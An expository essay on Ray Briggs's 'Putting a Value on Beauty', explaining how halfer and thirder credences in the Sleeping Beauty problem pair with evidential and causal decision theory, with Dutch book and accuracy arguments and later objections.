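# Briggs's "Putting a Value on Beauty": how Sleeping Beauty credences depend on decision theory

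## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the two rules Briggs compares

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about how confident a person should be that a coin landed heads when she has lost track of what day it is. Most philosophers answer either 1/2 or 1/3. In "Putting a Value on Beauty", Ray Briggs argues that the right answer depends on a separate dispute about how to make decisions. On this view, people who judge an act by what it causes should say 1/3, and people who judge it by what it is evidence for should say 1/2. A bookmaker can offer anyone who does the reverse a set of bets that they will accept and that guarantees them a loss.

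The paper came out in 2010, in the third volume of *Oxford Studies in Epistemology*. It began as a chapter of Briggs's 2009 MIT doctoral dissertation, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. Briggs is now Professor of Philosophy at the University of Chicago, according to the university's *ray briggs* page.

### Two answers to one question

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, having told her everything that follows. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through the rest of the experiment. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel exactly alike. When Beauty wakes, what should her credence in heads be? (A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true.)

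Adam Elga defended the answer 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He credits the puzzle's name to Robert Stalnaker, later Briggs's supervisor, who had come across examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

A quick argument for 1/3 uses long-run frequencies, but it doesn't settle the question. If the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of all awakenings will follow heads. But as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2005), the coin also lands heads in about half of the experiments, and the puzzle is whether to count awakenings or experiments.

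Elga's main argument, which does not use frequencies, starts from what Beauty knows when she wakes. It is Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider the two days equally likely, because they feel identical and the world is the same whichever day it is. Her credences in the two tails awakenings must therefore already be equal.

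Now suppose instead that she learned that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well leave the toss until Monday night, and Elga holds that this should make no difference to her credence. Heads would then be the outcome of a fair toss still to come, and deserve 1/2. So her credences in the two Monday awakenings must be equal as well. All three are equal, and they sum to 1:

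| Elga | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1/3 |

This result is odd because Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn nothing surprising in between and nobody will have given her the drug yet. Elga accepts this and takes it as a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you are certain you will have some credence tomorrow, without new information or any mental mishap along the way, you should have it today. Elga argues that Beauty's credence changes because the day has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday, knowing the day gave her no evidence about heads. When she wakes, she has to consider that it may be Tuesday, in which case the coin certainly landed tails.

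David Lewis, replying in 2001, refused to let the credence move. Beauty starts at 1/2 and gets no new information that bears on the coin, so she should stay at 1/2. (Frank Arntzenius noted that the argument needs a further premise, that she loses no such information either.) Lewis agreed with Elga that the two tails awakenings deserve equal credence, which gives:

| Lewis | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
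| Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1/4 |

A problem arises when Beauty learns that it is Monday. She rules out Tuesday and rescales her remaining credences, so her credence in heads becomes (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads. Lewis accepted this consequence. A Lewisian halfer is someone who answers 1/2 on waking and 2/3 on learning that it is Monday.

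Halpern thinks a halfer can avoid the 2/3. Elga's argument treats Beauty's credence in heads *given* that it is Monday as the credence she would have on *learning* that it is Monday, but the two can differ. Halpern borrows an example from Thomason, in which a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is might be sure that, if she were unfaithful, he would never learn of it. His credence that he will learn of it, given that she is unfaithful, is therefore very low. But if he does learn that she is unfaithful, he can hardly doubt that he has learned it. Similarly, Beauty could have credence 2/3 in heads given that it is Monday and still have credence 1/2 when told that it is Monday.

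### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's place in it

Briggs traces the dispute to a difference between two kinds of belief. Some beliefs concern only what the world is like, such as the belief that flossing prevents tooth decay. If two people in the same world share such a belief, they are either both right or both wrong. Other beliefs also concern the believer's own place in the world. Napoleon and a deluded stranger may both believe "I am Napoleon", but only Napoleon is right.

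John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens shows why the second kind doesn't reduce to the first. Lingens, who has lost his memory, is wandering in the Stanford library when he finds a biography of himself. In Briggs's embellished version, an oracle wrote the book, and it includes the aisle and floor where Lingens is standing that day. He can memorize the whole book and still not find the exit, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens or that today is the day the book describes.

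Philosophers use centered worlds to represent what Lingens lacks. A centered world is a possible world together with a person and a time in it, so it specifies who one is and what time it is. A center is a position in a world that the agent might occupy, for all she knows. Beauty's centers are her awakenings, one in the heads world and two in the tails world.

The standard rule for changing one's mind copes badly with this. Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E, one's new credence in any claim A should be

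Cr_new(A) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E).

Briggs takes an example from Christopher Meacham. At noon you are certain that it is noon, so your credence that it is 12:01 is zero. A minute later, you look at the clock and see that it is 12:01. Conditionalizing on this means dividing by zero. Mathematicians can stipulate values for such cases in any number of ways, but conditionalization gives no reason to pick one over another. The ordinary passage of time is enough to cause this problem. Beauty has it too when she wakes, since on Sunday she was certain that it was Sunday.

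Briggs's solution is to split the agent's state of belief into two parts. The first, Cr_u, is her uncentered credence, meaning her degrees of belief about what the world is like, leaving out where she is in it. The second is N_W, the number of centers she might occupy in each world W that she considers possible.

Briggs splits new evidence in the same way, taking the strongest claim about the world alone that follows from the evidence, conditionalizing Cr_u on that claim, and then recounting the centers. This solves the clock problem because, although "It is 12:01" conflicts with "it is noon", the corresponding claim about the world (that it has a 12:01 in it, with you looking at a clock) is consistent with everything you believed.

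When Beauty wakes, Cr_u is still 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, while N_W is 1 for the heads world and 2 for the tails world. If she learns that it is Monday, Cr_u does not change, and N_W becomes 1 for both worlds.

### The two rules

What remains is to say how Cr_u and N_W combine into the agent's actual credence, Cr. The Halfer Rule, which Briggs finds in Halpern and Meacham under other notation, ignores the count:

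Cr(A) = Cr_u(A).

The Thirder Rule, which Briggs credits to a later paper of Elga's, weights each world by it:

Cr(A) = [sum of Cr_u(W) × N_W over the worlds W where A is true] / [sum of Cr_u(W) × N_W over all worlds W].

The denominator only makes the credences add up to 1. On waking, Beauty's credence in heads under the Thirder Rule is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. Once she knows that it is Monday, her credence in heads is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

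| Credence in heads | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both rules also apply to a biased coin. If the coin lands heads with probability b, the Halfer Rule gives heads a credence of b on waking and the Thirder Rule gives it b / (2 − b), so a thirder would answer 1/2 when b is 2/3. Halpern, who works with equivalent definitions, proves that the two rules agree exactly when every world with nonzero probability has the same number of centers. Almost nobody has to choose between the rules in daily life, because people are usually sure enough of who and when they are that each world they consider possible has one center.

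Neither rule determines how Beauty should divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday within the tails world, and the division does not affect her credence in heads. Briggs treats equal division as optional, although it looks natural and both Elga and Lewis assume it. This is partly because Brian Weatherson pointed out that equal shares cannot add up to 1 in a world with infinitely many centers, one for each whole number.

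The Halfer Rule and the Lewisian halfer agree on Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes, but Briggs defends only the Halfer Rule, on the grounds that Lewis got 2/3 by conditionalizing and that conditionalization is useless for evidence about one's own location. This objection seems too broad. Conditionalization can't take Beauty from Sunday to Monday, but once she is awake and unsure of the day, she gives some credence to its being Monday, so the formula involves no division by zero and yields Lewis's 2/3. The clock example shows that a halfer needs some other general rule, but not that 2/3 is wrong in this case. Briggs also has a better reason, which is that Kai Draper and Joel Pust (2008) constructed a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who updates as Lewis does.

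### Decision theories, bets and deception

Betting arguments depend on a theory of which bets an agent will accept. Decision theorists agree that an agent should maximize expected value but disagree about how to define it, as Briggs remarks at the start of *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (2010). According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it.

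The standard case where they conflict is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. The million is there only if the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is in it. CDT recommends taking both boxes because her choice can't change whether the predictor has already put the million in the box. However likely she thinks it is that the million is there, taking both gets her $1,000 more.

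A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and that an agent accepts one by one, knowing how they are offered. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a simple example. Someone whose credence is 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it won't should pay $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She then spends $1.10 and collects exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers use Dutch books to test credences, and conclude that something is wrong with credences that commit someone to a sure loss.

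Briggs stresses the phrase "knowing how they are offered" because the bets must arrive in the way the agent expects. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow is 1/2, so she will pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, or for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her the rain ticket only if tomorrow will be dry, and the no-rain ticket only if it will be wet. She loses every time, but there is nothing wrong with her credence of 1/2. She would have refused either ticket had she known the bookmaker's policy. Some writers state the condition in terms of what the bookmaker knows and the bettor doesn't, but Briggs thinks this misses the point, since a bookmaker can mislead someone by accident.

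This condition is easy to break in Beauty's case because she can learn what day it is from being offered a bet. Briggs gives the example of a supposed Dutch book against thirders, which they attribute to Halpern. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that gains her $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/2 in heads. On waking she accepts a bet that loses her $20 on heads and gains her $10 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/3. (In the full version, each payoff includes a tiny sweetener so that she positively wants the bet.) She appears to lose $5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20 = −5) or tails (−15 + 10 = −5).

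But whether the book works depends on how often the bookmaker offers the second bet. If he offers it only on Monday, and Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads rises to 1/2, the bet is worth −$5 to her, and she declines. If he offers it at every awakening, she takes it twice after tails and gains $5 overall (−15 + 10 + 10). He can guarantee her loss only by letting her expect two offers and then making one. Briggs takes this objection from Christopher Hitchcock, and it is decisive against the book as they describe it.

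Halpern's own text, however, has a different second bet. Beauty is offered the bet at every awakening, knowing that it counts only once per experiment, however many times she accepts. Nobody deceives her, and if she accepts, she does lose $5 either way.

Whether a thirder accepts the bet depends on what she thinks her acceptance does. Suppose she follows CDT and expects to say yes at any other awakening. After tails, saying yes now adds nothing, because the bet is already in force. After heads, it costs her $20. At a credence of 1/3 in heads, accepting is worth about −$6.67 to her, so she declines. If she instead expects to say no at the other awakening, the bet is exactly fair, so the verdict is a little unstable. A thirder who follows EDT reasons that if she says yes now, she says yes every time, which brings in $10 after tails. She finds the bet fair, accepts it with the sweetener, and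 loses her $5.

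## Which pairings lose money for certain, and why the other two cannot

Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) gives a simpler set of bets than Halpern's, aimed at halfers instead of thirders. His bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and forgets what she forgets. He never knows more about the day than she does, so he has to offer her the same bet at every awakening.

### Hitchcock's bets and Briggs's bets

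| Hitchcock's book | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Waking bet, Monday | +$10 | −$10 |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

At a credence of 1/2 in heads, each bet looks fair. With sweeteners added, a halfer who bets in line with her credences will want all of them, and she will lose almost $5 however the coin lands.

But a halfer need not bet in line with her credences. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, anticipated a book of this kind and saw that it fails against halfers who follow EDT. He argued by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Briggs shows the same result using only expected values.

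Suppose Beauty is awake, and is certain that after tails she makes the same choice on both days. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting now as proof that she accepts on the other day too. After tails, then, accepting goes with a loss of $20, and a halfer values the waking bet at

1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × (−$20) = −$5.

Refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. (The dissertation gives −$10 here, which has the right sign but is double the correct amount.)

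If she follows CDT, she counts only what her present choice causes, and that choice has no effect on what she does on the other day. After tails, if she accepts on the other day, she ends up $20 down by accepting now and $10 down by refusing. If she refuses on the other day, she ends up $10 down by accepting now and loses nothing by refusing. Either way, accepting now costs her $10 after tails. It gains her $10 after heads, so a halfer considers the bet fair and takes it for the sweetener. She does the same at every awakening and loses her $5. She may well foresee this, but that doesn't change what her present choice causes.

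Briggs's new book is for thirders who follow EDT. It resembles Halpern's, except that the $10 on tails becomes two payments of $5, one at each awakening:

| Briggs's book | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Waking bet, Monday | −$20 | +$5 |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | no bet | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

An EDT thirder expects to win $5 at each of the two awakenings after tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0 and accepts it if a sweetener is added. A CDT thirder counts only the $5 from her present choice, so she values the bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $5 ≈ −$3.33 and refuses it.

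Here are the values of both waking bets for all four pairings. They leave out the sweeteners, which lead an agent to accept a bet whose value is zero.

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet | Bets as if heads had probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | $0 | −$7.50 | 1/2 |
| EDT halfer | −$5 | −$5 | 1/3 |
| CDT thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 | 1/3 |
| EDT thirder | −$10 | $0 | 1/5 |

### Counting the awakenings once

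Beauty has to include the number of awakenings, N_W, exactly once in her calculation, which explains the pattern in the table. A thirder includes it in her beliefs, doubling the weight of the tails world because she wakes twice there. Someone who follows EDT doubles the payoff after tails instead, because she expects to bet twice. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, points out that multiplying a world's probability has the same effect on the decision as multiplying its payoff. The EDT halfer and the CDT thirder therefore accept and refuse the same bets.

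The CDT halfer does not account for the number of awakenings when she bets, so she gives too little weight to payoffs after tails. The EDT thirder accounts for it twice, because she considers tails twice as likely as heads and also doubles the payoff after tails. Each dollar on tails therefore counts four times as much for her as a dollar on heads, and she bets as if heads had a probability of 1/5.

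The Sunday bet only turns an expected loss into a certain one. Hitchcock's waking bet, taken at every awakening, wins $10 after heads and costs a total of $20 after tails. Judged on Sunday, when everyone gives heads 1/2, that is an expected loss of $5. The Sunday bet is fair, and it moves $15 from the heads outcome to the tails outcome, so Beauty loses $5 either way. A bookmaker can do this with any waking bet whose expected total, judged on Sunday, is negative. To avoid a sure loss, Beauty has to refuse all such bets when she wakes.

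### Why the safe pairings cannot lose for certain

Briggs's proof that two of the pairings are immune has two steps. Let X_W be the amount that a bet pays in world W each time the agent accepts it. She bets at what Briggs calls thirder odds if she accepts a bet exactly when

sum over worlds W of Cr_u(W) × N_W × X_W > 0.

The first step is to show that both safe pairings bet in this way. For a CDT thirder, accepting now adds X_W in world W, whatever she does at other awakenings. She weights that amount by her credence in W, which the Thirder Rule supplies, so accepting is worth

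[sum of Cr_u(W) × N_W × X_W] / [sum of Cr_u(W) × N_W].

The denominator is positive, so the value is positive exactly when the numerator is, and the numerator is the sum in the definition of thirder odds. An EDT halfer expects to accept at all N_W awakenings if she accepts now, so for her the bet is worth N_W × X_W in world W. Her credence in W is Cr_u(W). Multiplying the two and adding the results across worlds gives the same sum, without the denominator. In Beauty's case the denominator is 3/2, the expected number of awakenings, so the EDT halfer's figures in the table are one and a half times the CDT thirder's.

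The second step is to show that nobody who bets at thirder odds can fall for a Dutch book. This is easy as long as the agent's uncentered credences stay the same throughout, as Beauty's do. A bet that pays X_W at each of the N_W awakenings in world W pays N_W × X_W in total, so the sum she checks before accepting a bet is its expected total payoff, as judged before the experiment begins. She never accepts a bet for which this sum is negative, so the expected total of all her bets together can't be negative either, which means she can't lose money in every world.

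If she learns something about the world between two bets, she judges them by different credences, and it is no longer obvious that she can add them up. Briggs therefore imagines a second agent, who has the same uncentered credences but bets only once in each world. Every bet that the original agent accepts has a counterpart for the second agent. If the original bet has the same payoff X in every world of a group, and C is the expected number of centers in that group, the counterpart pays C × X once. For example, if the group consists of two equally likely worlds, one with one awakening and the other with three, and the bet wins $10 at each awakening, the original agent wins either $10 or $30 in total and the second agent wins $20.

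The imaginary agent accepts the counterpart whenever the original agent accepts the bet, because the count has only moved into the payoff. Each group also contains a world with at least C centers and a world with at most C. If the bet wins, the original agent wins at least as much as the imaginary one in the first world, and if it loses, she loses no more than the imaginary one in the second. Briggs concludes that a bookmaker who could guarantee the original agent a loss could do the same to the imaginary agent.

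With several bets, the worlds that make this true of one bet may not make it true of another. Averaging solves this problem. If the groups are fine enough that every bet has a constant payoff within each group, the imaginary agent's total in a group is the average of the original agent's totals there, so if those were all losses, the imaginary agent's total would be a loss too.

Briggs then relies on a theorem, which they credit to Paul Teller (1973), that an agent who bets once per world and updates by conditionalization is immune to Dutch books. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, describes Teller's result the other way round: conditionalizing is the only way to avoid a Dutch book. (Teller himself attributed the idea to David Lewis.)

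The direction Briggs needs is not hard to show, however. If a conditionalizer accepts a bet after learning E, the bet has a positive expected value given E. Before she knows whether she will learn E, the prospect of that bet is worth the same amount multiplied by the probability of E, which is still positive. Every bet she will accept therefore has a positive expected value from the start, so together they can't guarantee a loss. The same reasoning works for the original agent if each payoff is counted once for each time she collects it, so the proof could do without the imaginary agent.

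One of the three assumptions Briggs states is that if an agent can't tell some awakenings in a world apart, she makes the same choice at all of them. Briggs argues that the agent's beliefs, desires and way of deciding are the same each time, so if these determine her choice, it will be the same too.

Another assumption is that accepting a bet gives Beauty no evidence about what she is betting on. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, mentions an exception, in which someone asks you to bet that you won't bet today. Briggs sets such cases aside because they cause trouble for every Dutch book argument. Briggs also assumes that accepting a bet causes no gains or losses beyond its payoff, which would be false of someone who thought she would go to hell for gambling.

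Conitzer noticed that Briggs makes a fourth assumption without stating it, namely that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. This assumption can fail, for instance if the researchers change the color of the room.

### Halfers who answer 2/3 on Monday

The proof covers halfers who follow the Halfer Rule, but not Lewisian halfers. In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) saw serious reasons to doubt Hitchcock's argument, and they avoided these problems with a Dutch book in which Beauty learns what day it is.

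Suppose a Lewisian halfer accepts Hitchcock's Sunday bet, which loses $15 on heads and gains $15 on tails. On Monday the researchers tell her the day, and the bookmaker offers her a second bet, which gains $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Her credence in heads is now 2/3, so this bet is fair, since 2/3 × $10 = 1/3 × $20. With sweeteners she accepts both bets, and she loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

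Following EDT doesn't help her. Once she knows it is Monday, she has only one center in each world and makes the Monday bet only once, so the two decision theories agree. As Conitzer notes, the book doesn't work against halfers who stay at 1/2. They value the Monday bet at −$5 and refuse it. Draper and Pust offered their book as an argument for 1/3, but it only counts against changing one's credence on Monday, which both the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule avoid.

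Briggs adds that a credence of 2/3 in heads makes Beauty vulnerable if she has it after *learning* that it is Monday, but a conditional credence of 2/3 in heads *given* that it is Monday need not. Suppose the bookmaker offers the same bet at every awakening without telling her the day, but cancels it if the day is Tuesday. A CDT halfer who divides her credence in tails equally between the two days values the bet at 1/2 × $10 + 1/4 × (−$20) = $0, so she accepts it once the sweetener is added and loses as before. An EDT halfer reasons that if she accepts now, then after tails she also accepts on Monday, when the bet counts. She therefore values it at 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × (−$20) = −$5 and declines.

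### Zhang's case against causal decision theory

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (March 2026), the physicist Jiaxuan Zhang uses both Dutch books to argue that the answer is 1/2. Zhang holds that CDT is unsuited to the problem and EDT fits it better, so thirders are the ones a bookmaker can exploit.

This is only a limited challenge to Briggs, who claims that if EDT is right, Beauty should be a halfer. Zhang accepts that and adds that EDT is right, at least here. A thirder who follows CDT still cannot be made to lose money for certain, so Zhang's case against thirders depends on three objections to CDT, none of which is very convincing.

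Zhang first observes that people normally apply CDT when the relevant facts are already settled, like the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If today is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice, and both halfers and thirders think Monday is the more likely day. But CDT depends on what an act influences, and agents have no influence over many future events. Beauty's Monday choice doesn't affect her Tuesday choice, because she will have forgotten it by then.

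Zhang next objects that a CDT halfer who expects to accept Hitchcock's bet on the other day faces an expected loss of about $5 whether she accepts now or not. A rational person would avoid this loss by staying out of the experiment, or by demanding that the researchers stop it as soon as she heard about the waking bet. Zhang thinks an EDT thirder has no such reason to leave, since neither of her options looks like a loss when she is awake.

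On Sunday, however, the EDT thirder does have a reason to leave. Her credence in heads is 1/2 that day, and she can work out that accepting Briggs's waking bet every time has an expected total of 1/2 × (−$20) + 1/2 × $10 = −$5. If leaving protects the CDT halfer from a Dutch book, it also protects the EDT thirder, and Zhang can no longer use Briggs's book against thirders.

The last objection concerns a version with 100 awakenings after tails. Zhang thinks Beauty would be more likely to choose differently at different awakenings, which should suit CDT better, yet a CDT halfer who kept accepting Hitchcock's bet would lose far more. She would lose more, but her credence may be the cause. A CDT thirder's credence in heads would be only 1/101, so she would value the bet at about −$9.80 and turn it down at every awakening.

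Schwarz gives a better reason not to blame CDT for the loss. Imagine you and another person each have a box, and a fair coin determines whether both contain $60 or both are empty. You keep any money you find in your own box, but you pay $40 for each empty box that either of you opens. Opening your box improves your expected result by $10, whatever the other person does, but if you both open, you can expect to lose $10 in total. Now suppose the other person is your clone, who will choose as you do, and you have already paid $65 for a bet that returns $140 if the boxes are empty. That was a good bet, with an expected profit of $5. If you follow CDT, you will still open your box, and you are certain to lose $5 overall.

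Your credence in heads was 1/2, as it should have been. You lose because you control only your own box. Schwarz thinks a CDT halfer in Beauty's position is in the same situation and is right to take the bets and pay the $5.

The comparison shows that a certain loss isn't always a sign of bad credences. This weakens Hitchcock's Dutch book as an argument against CDT halfers, and so weakens that part of Briggs's case. But it doesn't show that the halfer's credence is a good one. The box game has two players however the coin lands, so neither has a reason to lower their credence in heads. Beauty wakes twice only after tails, and thirders take this as their reason to lower theirs. A thirder can also refuse the bet without giving up CDT.

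Even if Zhang were right about CDT, there would be a problem with the 1/2. Zhang rejects the view that Beauty should stay at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, and says she should conditionalize in the ordinary way, which takes her to 2/3. Zhang allows her to answer 1/2 if she knows the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet, but in Zhang's version of the experiment they toss it on Sunday. A Beauty who takes Zhang's advice is therefore a Lewisian halfer, and Draper and Pust's Dutch book, which Zhang does not discuss, guarantees her a loss even though she follows EDT.

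## Tests beyond the original bets: accuracy and irrelevant information

Briggs's bets show which agents a bookmaker can exploit. Concluding that an agent who avoids the loss has the right credence requires a further inference, which some philosophers think is mistaken.

### Betting odds and belief

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree with Hitchcock that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads should therefore be 1/3.

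Their first example involves forged money. A bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers you an even bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, someone has swapped your notes and his for forgeries that neither of you can detect. Otherwise, all the money is real. You know this, and you should refuse the bet because you can lose real money but win only fake money. But the offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

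A second example is closer to Beauty's case. You seem to get two offers in a row to bet $10 on heads at even odds. After tails, both offers are real. After heads, one is real and you hallucinate the other, and you can't tell which is which. Your credence in heads is still 1/2, so each of the four positions you might be in (two after tails, two after heads) gets 1/4. Accepting is worth

1/4 × (−$10) + 1/4 × (−$10) + 1/4 × $10 + 1/4 × $0 = −$2.50,

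and you should refuse. Bradley and Leitgeb think that Beauty's situation is the same, except that she sleeps through the offer that you would hallucinate.

However, Beauty is awake when she gets an offer, so she knows that it is real. If the hallucinating agent learned that the offer was real, they would rule out one of their four positions, and their credence in heads would fall to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb challenge Hitchcock to name something that Beauty knows and the hallucinating agent doesn't, and the fact that the offer is real looks like a good candidate.

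A halfer can answer that Beauty was never going to be awake on Tuesday after heads, so she has no such possibility to rule out when she wakes. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, adds that possibility by having her dream on Tuesday even after heads. While she dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2. When she learns that the researchers have woken her today, principles that Lewisian halfers accept imply that her credence should drop below 1/2.

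Even so, Bradley and Leitgeb are right that bets alone don't reveal beliefs, because an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder accept the same bets with different credences. Milano points out that if halfers shouldn't bet at the odds that match their credences, it is harder to define a credence as the odds someone considers fair, and that a standard argument for having probabilistic credences relies on this definition. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, suggests that in such cases betting odds, rather than credences, guide rational action.

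Briggs admits to mixing practical and epistemic rationality, but replies that the usual defenses of probabilistic belief do the same. Dutch book arguments assume that a guaranteed loss of money is bad. Representation theorems, which derive an agent's credences from her preferences, start from rules for rational preference. Arguments from accuracy appeal to a less practical goal, but still require a view about the best way to achieve it.

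This answers people who reject practical arguments for beliefs altogether. It is less effective against Bradley and Leitgeb, who object only to cases where the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the agent can't tell. Briggs's result already allows for the gap between odds and credences, since it specifies how large the gap should be under each decision theory. But it can't show that an EDT halfer's beliefs are better than a CDT thirder's, or the reverse.

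### Accuracy instead of money

Briggs's second argument compares credences by their accuracy, without involving money. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between your credence in a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. If your credence in rain is 0.8, you score 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. In ordinary cases, you expect your own credence to score best, so you have no reason to misreport it. Briggs expects the argument to work for any other score with this property.

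Kierland and Monton proposed in 2005 that Beauty should minimize her expected inaccuracy, calculated from the objective chances. Briggs instead calculates it from her uncentered credences, because an agent may not know the chances or may have information they don't reflect, for instance when a reliable oracle has told her that a certain carbon-14 atom will decay within three months.

Let x be Beauty's credence in heads whenever she is awake. After heads, her inaccuracy is (1 − x)². After tails, it is x² on Monday and x² again on Tuesday, and there are two ways to combine these. Adding them gives

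expected total inaccuracy = (1/2)(1 − x)² + x²,

and averaging them gives

expected average inaccuracy = (1/2)(1 − x)² + (1/2)x².

The slope of the total is 3x − 1, so the total is lowest at x = 1/3. The slope of the average is 2x − 1, so the average is lowest at x = 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

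Briggs shows that this holds generally: the Thirder Rule minimizes the expected total, and the Halfer Rule minimizes the expected average.

Briggs pairs total inaccuracy with CDT and average inaccuracy with EDT. Beauty's inaccuracy on Monday doesn't cause her inaccuracy on Tuesday, so a causal decision theorist should count each awakening separately, at full weight. For an evidential decision theorist, being inaccurate now is conclusive evidence of being equally inaccurate at the other awakening. Briggs argues that if an evidential decision theorist also added up the scores, she would have an incentive to report too high a credence in worlds with many awakenings, so she should give each world the same weight, however many awakenings it contains.

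This argument is weaker than the betting argument. Losing $10 twice means losing $20, so an agent who cares about money has to add up her losses, but nothing similar forces her to add up inaccuracy or to average it.

Briggs is right that adding causes trouble for EDT. An EDT halfer who adds gets the lowest expected inaccuracy at 1/3, so she wants to move there. If she does and then recalculates with her new credences, she gets 1/5, and then 1/9. Averaging prevents this, but it makes any starting credence stable. For an EDT thirder who averages and uses her own credences, expected inaccuracy is (1/3)(1 − x)² + (2/3)x², which is lowest at 1/3, so she has no reason to change. A CDT halfer who uses her own credences and counts only her present awakening likewise has no reason to move from 1/2.

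Briggs gets a different result by weighting the worlds by uncentered credences, which are the credences Beauty had on Sunday. But the two decision theories agree on Sunday, because if she could adopt a plan to have credence x at every awakening, the plan would cause her inaccuracy on both days and also be evidence of it. She would still have to decide whether being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once. Neither decision theory settles this, because it depends on why accuracy matters.

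### Technicolor Beauty

Briggs also compares the rules by whether they are stable, a standard that involves neither bets nor scores. A stable rule doesn't change Beauty's credence in heads when information unrelated to the coin is added to the story.

Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty is a test case. A friend of Beauty's on the research team rolls a fair die on Sunday and leaves a colored paper where she will see it on waking. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, the order is reversed.

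| World (probability 1/4 each) | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, odd | red | asleep |
| Heads, even | blue | asleep |
| Tails, odd | red | blue |
| Tails, even | blue | red |

If Beauty wakes and sees red paper, she can rule out only the world with heads and an even roll. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them, so under the Halfer Rule her credence in heads is 1/3. The Thirder Rule also gives 1/3, because each remaining world has exactly one awakening with red paper. Blue paper gives the same results, so a halfer who would have answered 1/2 without the paper answers 1/3 whichever color she sees.

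Stalnaker pointed out to Briggs that Beauty could bring this about without a friend, by keeping a coin in her pocket and tossing it ten times whenever she wakes. She is very unlikely to get the same sequence on both days, so under the Halfer Rule her credence in heads falls almost to 1/3.

In Dorr's *A challenge for halfers*, Beauty sees the weather through a skylight. Each day it is in one of n equally likely states, independent of the other day's weather and of the coin. The Halfer Rule then gives heads a credence of n / (3n − 1), which is 1/2 if the weather never varies, 2/5 if there are two kinds of weather, and close to 1/3 if there are many. It seems absurd that her confidence in heads should depend on how many kinds of weather she can tell apart.

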